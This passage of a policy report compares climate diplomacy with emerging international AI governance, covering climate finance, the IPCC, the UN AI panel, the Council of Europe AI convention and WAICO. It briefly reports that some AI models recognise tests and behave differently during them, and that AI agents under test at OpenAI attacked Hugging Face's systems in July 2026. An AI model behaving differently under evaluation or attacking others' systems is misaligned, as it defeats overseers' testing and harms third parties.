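Pledges for 2035 came in even more slowly. Only 13 of the 195 members met the February 2025 deadline. By the end of September 2025, 64 had submitted or announced a pledge, and 60 of these covered 63 per cent of world emissions, according to Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*. A year later, about a third of countries still had not submitted one, and in November 2026 governments failed to agree on guidance on what features pledges should have.

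### The money as a test

The clearest numerical promise in climate diplomacy dates from Copenhagen in 2009, when richer countries pledged to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include most of the donors, counts the money from reports that the donors submit. By its count, they mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, then met the target two years late with $115.9 billion in 2022.

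Whether they met the promise depends on what counts as climate finance, which the promise did not define. Loans made up about 69 per cent of the public money in 2022, and the OECD counts a loan in full even though the borrower must repay it. The charity Oxfam counted only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, and discounted projects that had little to do with the climate. It put the real value of the 2022 money at $28 billion to $35 billion.

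Donors also decide which projects to label as climate finance. In 2023 Reuters found that Italy had counted money for chocolate and ice cream shops in Asia, and that Japan had counted a loan for a coal-fired power station in Bangladesh. Some donors relabelled aid that they would have given anyway, so the totals may overstate how much new money developing countries received. No independent body can remove such items from the totals, whereas under the Montreal Protocol donors and recipients approve projects jointly. An AI agency that promised poorer countries access to computing power would need to agree beforehand on what counts as providing it.

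| Promise | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year for developing countries | 2020 | Reached in 2022 by the OECD's count |
| At least $300 billion a year for developing countries | 2035 | Too early to judge |
| Triple the money for adapting to climate change | 2035 | No agreed starting figure |
| At least $1.2 billion for the Adaptation Fund | 2026–2029 | About $50 million pledged at the 2026 conference |
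| Fund for loss and damage | None | Nearly $800 million pledged by late 2025, about half of it paid |

Governments agreed on the $300 billion goal in Baku in November 2024. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, and India's negotiator called the result an "optical illusion" after the chair declared it adopted. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what about $218 billion bought in 2022. That would still be almost twice the amount the OECD counted for 2022, but loans and private investment again count towards the goal.

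The Adaptation Fund helps poorer countries prepare for floods, droughts and other effects of warming. Figures for the fund come from Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Governments made a broader promise in 2025 to triple adaptation money, but a year later they could not agree on which amount to triple. Early drafts at the 2026 conference proposed $120 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*, but later drafts dropped the figure.

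The loss and damage fund, which governments agreed to create in 2022, pays for harm that countries can no longer avoid. By November 2026, 119 developing countries had submitted 176 requests totaling about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The fund had set aside $250 million for its first round of grants, less than a tenth of the amount requested.

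### Did Paris lower the expected warming?

UNEP's latest projections, published in October 2026, are for 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if countries continue their current policies and 2.6°C if they fully carry out their pledges. If they also kept their longer-term promises to reach net zero, removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit, warming would be about 2.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The earlier figures in the table are from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025).

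| Year of report | Current policies | Pledges carried out in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Small changes in these numbers may have little to do with what governments did that year. In 2025, 0.1°C of the improvement came from a change of method. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributed the worse outlook in 2026 to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. The gap between policies and pledges narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

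Either path is far from the Paris goal. UNEP no longer thinks the world can keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C target, and in its best remaining scenario warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before falling. For that, emissions in 2035 would have to be 45 per cent lower than in 2025, while the current pledges would lower them by 11 to 15 per cent. It would also mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may not be possible.

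Projected warming was higher before the Paris Agreement. UNEP has said that projections were around 3–3.5°C at the time of the agreement, and e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* cites figures of up to 5°C. Measuring progress from the higher figure overstates what Paris achieved, because projections near 5°C typically assumed an enormous expansion of coal burning, which many energy analysts already considered unlikely.

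UNEP claims that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections and encouraging renewable energy and new policies, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics also gives the agreement credit. The argument is that regular pledges make governments set domestic targets, which officials, courts and investors then act on. Most large economies have adopted a net zero date since 2015. Even a pledge without a penalty can matter if it leads a power company to expect stricter rules during a coal plant's forty-year life and decide not to build it.

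The rival explanation is that clean energy became cheap and governments acted for their own reasons. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, after German subsidies created a market and Chinese manufacturers expanded production. Both developments began before the Paris Agreement. Solar and wind power have since grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The United States passed its largest climate law in 2022 and repealed much of it in 2025, while its duties under Paris stayed the same.

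The pledges give some support to this view. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that the countries on track to meet their pledges typically set targets much weaker than what existing trends would achieve anyway. The Kyoto years suggest something similar. By 2012 Canada's emissions, excluding forests, were nearly a fifth above their 1990 level despite its binding target. American emissions were only a few per cent above their 1990 level even though the United States had no target, partly because cheap gas had replaced coal.

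The two explanations overlap, because climate diplomacy was one reason governments subsidised solar power. The Paris Agreement probably had the most effect in countries whose governments wanted to act and could use the pledge against opponents at home. It has done little to restrain governments that did not want to act. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

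### How the IPCC works

The convention relies on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for its science. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP created the panel in 1988, and the UN has used it as a model for its new scientific panel on AI. The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Every five to seven years it produces three large reports, on the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to reduce emissions, followed by a synthesis.

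Governments agree on an outline for each IPCC report and nominate scientists, and the panel's elected leaders choose the authors. More than 700 people worked on the three main reports of the latest round, which ended in 2023, and the IPCC paid none of them. Authors write several drafts and must respond to every comment from outside experts and governments. The report on the physical climate alone drew about 78,000 comments.

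Government delegates then approve each report's summary line by line, usually over about a week. Any government can object to a sentence, but the report's authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. In 2014 the delegates removed charts of emissions by country income group from one summary because some governments feared the charts would be used against them in negotiations. Robert Stavins, one of the authors, suggested calling it a summary *by* policymakers instead of *for* them. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read, because delegates do not edit the chapters.

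This procedure makes the summaries cautious, but it also gives them authority. Saudi Arabia, the United States and the Marshall Islands have all approved the same sentences, so none of them can easily dismiss the findings later. The first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations for the convention. A 2018 report showed that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050, and many governments adopted that date.

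The IPCC's best-known mistake was a claim in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report, and the panel withdrew the claim in 2010. It then adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest.

The panel's central budget is small, usually under 10 million Swiss francs a year, and comes almost entirely from voluntary contributions. Universities and host governments bear much of the real cost by paying salaries and providing support staff. Since 2024, governments have argued over whether the panel's next three reports should be ready for the second stocktake in 2028. At the November 2026 climate conference, Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya tried to delay the reports, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. Some developing countries say that a faster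 timetable would leave out their scientists and studies. Their concern is reasonable, but a delay would also let governments assess their progress in 2028 without the latest science.

### The United States leaves

President Trump started the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The first withdrawal lasted less than four months, until President Biden rejoined in February 2021. On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States out of the IPCC and the 1992 convention itself. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice. The Senate had approved the convention, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without another Senate vote.

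Countries can leave the Paris Agreement without penalty. With the United States leaving, the secretariat loses its largest contributor, which was responsible for more than a fifth of its core budget. Michael Bloomberg, the American businessman, offered in 2025 to help cover the missing money. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes that year, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a return to coal. A president hostile to climate policy might have allowed the same rise if the country had stayed in the agreement, which would not have penalised it.

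### No deal in Antalya

The annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Turkey presided and Australia led the negotiations, which overran by almost 50 hours, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The final text did not mention fossil fuels by name, though it referred to capturing and storing carbon, a technology that critics say producers use to justify drilling. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft.

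Accounts differ over who was responsible for the collapse. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, blames the European Union for threatening to walk out when many developing countries would have accepted the text. Sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had agreed to a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to passages on trade. But Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) reports that Russia had ruled out any mention of fossil fuels. If so, a bargain between the EU and Saudi Arabia would not have been enough to secure agreement.

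The lost text was a political statement and would not have changed anyone's duties under the Paris Agreement. Members adopted 46 decisions on other matters, including rules for carbon markets and the future of the Adaptation Fund, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They could not agree to extend the work programme for cutting emissions, although cutting emissions is the purpose of the whole system.

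Almost 200 governments have to reach these decisions by consensus. They never adopted the voting rule in the convention's draft rules of procedure, partly because oil exporters opposed it. They therefore have no equivalent of the two-thirds vote that tightened the ozone treaty. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the talks, was among those who blamed the consensus rule afterwards, but The News International's *COP31 failure* (2026) points out that changing it would also require consensus. Bowen expects more from smaller coalitions, such as the one that formed after the 2025 conference to plan an exit from fossil fuels. Its members can move ahead without Russia or Saudi Arabia, though they cannot commit either country to producing less oil.

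## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The UN's main responses to AI so far are a panel of 40 experts, loosely modelled on the IPCC, and an annual two-day conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 and gave neither the power to inspect companies or bind governments.

### Seven proposals and what became of them

The advisory body that Guterres announced in 2023 published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members considered an international AI agency but did not yet recommend one. They thought governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. In the meantime they made seven smaller recommendations. World leaders took up several of these the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement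 on digital technology.

| Recommended in 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Created in August 2025 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Created in August 2025, but meets once a year |
| Global fund for AI | Guterres is seeking $3 billion |
| Network to build skills in poorer countries | Guterres announced one in July 2026 |
| AI office in the UN secretariat | Became an office for digital technology in general |
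| Exchange for AI standards | Left to existing standards organisations |
| Global framework for AI data | Passed to a UN working group on data governance |

Governments diluted the proposal for an AI office, preferring an office with a wider remit, built around the staff of the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. It opened in January 2025 as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and now coordinates the panel's secretariat.

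The UN General Assembly set the rules for the panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which members adopted without a vote. The panel must summarise existing research in one report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular topics. It has no right to test a model, visit a laboratory or demand data. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*.

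Both bodies must also stay out of military matters. The panel can study whether AI helps terrorists make biological weapons, but it considers the same question about militaries outside its mandate. The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties mostly addressed what governments and their armies might do, so the panel's mandate leaves out much of what made those treaties necessary.

### Choosing forty experts

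The panel had more than 2,600 candidates. According to Guterres in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, Gill's office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. Candidates had to declare their conflicts of interest, though the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations.

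The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The United States, China and Germany have two each. Mila's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Some members have ties to industry. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang founded the cloud computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba.

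The United States had let the resolution pass in August 2025, but it requested a recorded vote on the appointments, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The members will serve until 11 February 2029.

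### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at an AI summit in New Delhi the following week that the Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as he had told the Security Council in September 2025. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold the technology back.

This argument works much better against an international inspectorate than against the panel, which controls nothing. American officials may be more worried about what the panel could lead to. The IPCC's first report helped start negotiations for a climate treaty, and the AI panel has already called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers.

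### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The members first met in March and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

The panel's findings on safety tests are the most useful for designing an international agency. AI companies largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which are assessed independently. Testing is also becoming harder, because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and no reliable way to keep control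 of highly autonomous systems.

The panel also showed that an agency would need to cover few countries. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15 per cent. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Inspectors with access to only those two countries could reach about 90 per cent of this computing power and the developers of 88 per cent of the models. Private companies made 91 per cent of the models, so governments would also have to give inspectors the right to inspect businesses.

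Other findings concern countries that use AI but have little say in its development. AI developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, were taking no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

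The panel acknowledged that it did not know whether AI's help with individual tasks would make whole economies more productive, or how far AI had raised the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. One study found that employment of young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel counted more than 40 types of rules and other governance tools for AI but found little evidence on whether they work.

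The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Before then, the panel plans to publish briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance tools. These briefs may be more valuable than another broad survey, since much of the preliminary report repeats earlier work, including the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs.

### Faster than the IPCC, and further from governments

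The AI panel works far faster than the IPCC, whose cycle takes five to seven years. But in describing its process, the panel mentions no outside review of drafts and presents wider consultation with experts as a later step. A report produced this quickly is more likely to contain mistakes, but the IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. The panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for six years, about the length of an IPCC cycle, the tasks would become at least a thousand times longer.

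Governments also have less control over the AI panel's text. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. In the final version, governments can nominate candidates and the Assembly appoints the members, but governments do not approve the panel's text.

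Governments don't approve the AI panel's report line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, so any government can dismiss it as the opinion of 40 people. Even the members promise only "broad" agreement and don't have to endorse every point. Bengio and Ressa also chose not to recommend policies, to keep the panel out of politics. This protects the panel's reputation but lets governments praise the science without acting on it.

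Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's preliminary report leaves open how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". The panel does have some protections. Its members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and the UN staff who help edit the report answer to the panel on its content. Publishing the members' declarations of interest would be an easy way to add to these protections.

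### Two days in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The European Union gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

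The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building capacity first, meaning developing the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. A UN agency that follows its members' wishes may therefore spend more effort on training and equipment than on checking AI companies. The same tension arises in the IAEA's budget negotiations.

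The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online (2026), a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. Governments did not sign an agreement at the Geneva meeting.

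The main result was a summary that López and Tammsaar wrote themselves. It lists four "areas of emerging convergence", reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise, but countries must weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills between countries call for investment and cooperation.
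- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Almost any government could accept these statements without changing what it does. Civil society groups had asked for the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four areas contains a prohibition.

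The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task than López and Tammsaar did. The resolution asks them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These would not be binding, but governments would have to negotiate them. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when members may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

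### Who pays

The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a budget. In resolution 79/325, it asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which are to be public. The panel's secretariat has thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, and said the panel could not have done its work without them. The preliminary report names these donors but does not state how much they gave or what the panel costs.

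The secretariat borrows much of its staff. The report lists eight people from Gill's office, including two who work on fundraising and logistics. Three editors came from the UN University, and other UN departments and agencies lent nine people to help record the panel's work.

Existing resources were running out in 2026. On the day the panel released its report, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, told reporters that the organisation had no cash beyond August, according to Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). The United States owed about $2 billion, including debts from earlier years, and China owed about $430 million. The day before the release, the Assembly had eased the problem slightly by agreeing to change, for a four-year trial, a rule that made the UN return unspent money to its members.

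It is unclear whether the shortage has reduced the panel's support. But the United States, which lost the vote on the panel by 117 to 2, is supposed to pay 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Late payment strains everything the UN must fund from existing resources. Voluntary gifts protect the panel somewhat but make it depend on a few donors.

The proposed Global Fund on AI is a much larger request. Guterres asked in New Delhi for $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He called this less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest companies. The $3 billion is two-thirds of the total that the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has granted since the early 1990s.

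Guterres's appeal mentioned no money received, and in July the panel still described the fund as a proposal. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the initiatives the next Secretary-General will have to carry forward. Unlike the ozone fund, which helped bring China and India into a treaty, the AI fund offers donors no commitment in return.

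### No one inside the laboratories

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argues that the UN should focus on examining AI models where companies build them. It studies AI's effects and helps countries use the technology, but it has no staff who can examine models this way. Britain and the United States already test leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina proposes that the UN set up a small evaluation unit and invite the companies to extend those agreements to it.

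A serious incident illustrated his point days after the Dialogue ended. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). No UN body had the right to ask OpenAI for its records.

Accascina's unit would be cheap and need no treaty, but it would depend on companies and probably face American opposition. He is encouraged by the IAEA, which he says the United States and the Soviet Union built because they preferred "mutual visibility". This overstates their openness, because both countries kept control over what its inspectors could see on their territory. A UN unit that tested models by invitation might have similarly limited access.

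The panel's defenders argue that governments need to agree on the facts before they can agree on rules. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that Guterres's advisers spent almost a year studying the international debate and concluded that it lacked a scientific basis. The European Commission's Roberto Viola told the Dialogue that the world needed a credible, independent scientific baseline. Such a baseline is especially valuable to governments that cannot afford to test AI themselves and would otherwise have to rely on companies or on the United States and China.

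The Dialogue also lets those governments take part in international talks on AI. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other places for international cooperation are disappearing. At a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several participants said the panel's report had helped widen the UN's attention beyond building capacity to include safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and saw no clear path from them to action.

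The ozone treaties support starting with evidence, since countries cooperated on research before making the first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. But scientists could measure the ozone layer without permission from the companies that made the chemicals, while the AI panel has to rely on published research and what developers disclose. The panel also warns in its report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

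## Two AI treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have drawn up two treaties on AI outside the UN. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, opened the first for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The second is the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025 and 29 countries signed in Shanghai a year later. As of December 2026, the Council of Europe's convention is still not in force, and WAICO has barely begun to organise.

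### What the European convention requires

The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Almost every article in the text (Council of Europe, 2024) uses "shall", the word that nearly stopped the Paris Agreement, but the duties are often loose. For example, governments shall "adopt or maintain" measures to protect privacy, so a government that considers its existing laws good enough need not change them. The table lists some of the more specific duties.

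| Subject | What a government must do | How much choice it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | Give those affected enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain | Applies as far as its other international obligations require remedies |
| Chatbots | Try to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine | "As appropriate for the context" |
| AI-generated content | Set transparency rules, including on identifying such content | Rules may vary with the context and the risk |
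| Risk management | Have harms to rights and democracy assessed, monitored and documented | Measures may vary with how severe and likely the harm is |
| Testing | Require tests before first use and after significant changes | "Where appropriate" |
| Bans | Consider whether to prohibit certain uses | The government judges which uses are unacceptable |

These duties suit harms that courts and regulators already deal with, such as a computer system that wrongly refuses someone a benefit. The duties most relevant to the catastrophic risks that led OpenAI to propose an agency are those on testing and bans, and both leave the decision to each government.

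### Companies, armies and unreleased models

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, which build most of the leading models, a government must "address risks" but can choose whether to apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies, and can change it at any time.

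Only three signatories have declared how they will cover companies so far, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's rules to companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

The exemptions matter even more for advanced AI. Governments need not apply the convention when they use AI to protect their national security interests, although they are still expected to respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all, much as the UN panel's mandate excludes military matters.

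Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption covers much of what an AI company does before it releases a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing at OpenAI. A regulator could argue that the convention covers such tests because breaking into another company's systems threatens people's privacy, but the text does not settle the point. An agency with the power to hold back a dangerous model would have to do much of its work before release.

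### Reports that nobody has to check

Each government must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done. The reports go to a conference of the parties, made up of the governments that have joined, which decides what form the reports should take. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes. The text gives it no power to visit a country, demand a company's records or penalise a breach.

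This is transparency reporting, and it is weaker than the climate system, where outside experts at least examine the calculations. The convention leaves checking to national bodies, requiring each government to set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with enough powers, expertise and money. A strong regulator could be a serious check on a ministry or a company. But if a government appointed a weak one, the other parties could do little except raise the matter at the conference. The European Court of Human Rights, a Council of Europe institution, can already hear AI cases under the older European Convention on Human Rights, but the new treaty gives it no additional role.

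A government can leave the AI convention on a little over three months' notice. Changing the text is much harder because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so a single government could block a new rule on AI agents indefinitely. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, two-thirds of the members can tighten limits for everyone.

The convention has no staff or budget of its own. The Council of Europe's existing secretariat would serve the conference, and parties outside the organisation, such as Canada or Japan, would each negotiate a contribution to the cost.

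### One ratification in two years

Ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed the convention on the first day. Albania became the 21st on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026 and was still the only one to have done so on 25 September, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Even if the other four ratifications had come the next day, the three-month waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 January 2027.

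The requirement for three member states is harder to meet because none of the 27 EU countries, all of which belong to the Council of Europe, has signed the convention separately. The ratifications would therefore have to come from the 15 member states that have signed, among them Britain, Norway and Switzerland, or from new signatories. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance makes ratification unlikely for now.

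Portfolio's article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far governments have mainly used it to express support for a principle. Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification may require legal reviews and new laws. Some governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which could gradually create shared expectations that limit their freedom but not that of rival countries.

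The EU could ratify first because it had already passed the AI Act, so its ratification is weak evidence that the convention will change what governments do. Until the convention binds them, signatories have a legal duty not to defeat its object and purpose, but they don't have to carry it out.

### How WAICO gained 37 members

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

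For almost a year, no country formally announced plans to join, according to a Reuters report relayed in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Then 29 signed on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), published by CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania also joined, bringing the total to 37, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China.

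WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU country. Georgia is the only country to have signed both AI treaties. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their national population figures add up to only about 40 per cent of the world's people, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

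### What the WAICO agreement sets up

Under the agreement, a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the official aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

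SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: building skills and widening access to AI in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards, help different systems work together and support open-source software.

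Safety is one of WAICO's aims, but none of these accounts describes inspections, penalties, or a duty to test a model, report an accident or hold back a dangerous system, so a country could apparently be a member in good standing whatever its companies build.

The same accounts leave out how the Council votes, how members share the costs and how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. These rules will largely determine who controls WAICO. If every member has one vote, the others could outvote China, but they may be reluctant to if China pays most of the costs. Announcements describe WAICO as established, but it is unclear whether the agreement is legally in force.

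WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and Kazakhstan has offered to host an office for Central Asia. SESEC reported that WAICO had 37 members while it was still settling its leadership and governance. Neither SESEC nor Xinhua mentions a budget, staff numbers or any programme WAICO has funded. The nuclear test ban's preparatory commission, by contrast, has regular funding and a working network even though its treaty isn't in force.

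### Whose 5,000 training places?

On 17 July, the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that developing countries would get 5,000 AI training places. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions these places in the same sentence as WAICO's launch, which gives the impression that the new organisation is offering them.

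China made the promise. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek news report, attributes it to Xi and describes it separately from the WAICO agreement. Caixin Global (2026), in a summary it labels as AI-generated, also reports that China will provide the places, over five years. That would be about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. InfoCom's report includes seminars in the total, so a place could be in a degree course or an afternoon seminar.

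Xi also promised to set up AI application centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and to provide a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries. China may eventually run some of these projects through WAICO, which could then easily get credit for aid that China would have given anyway, a problem also seen in climate finance. A fair account of WAICO's achievements would count only what members fund through it.

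### Access and influence

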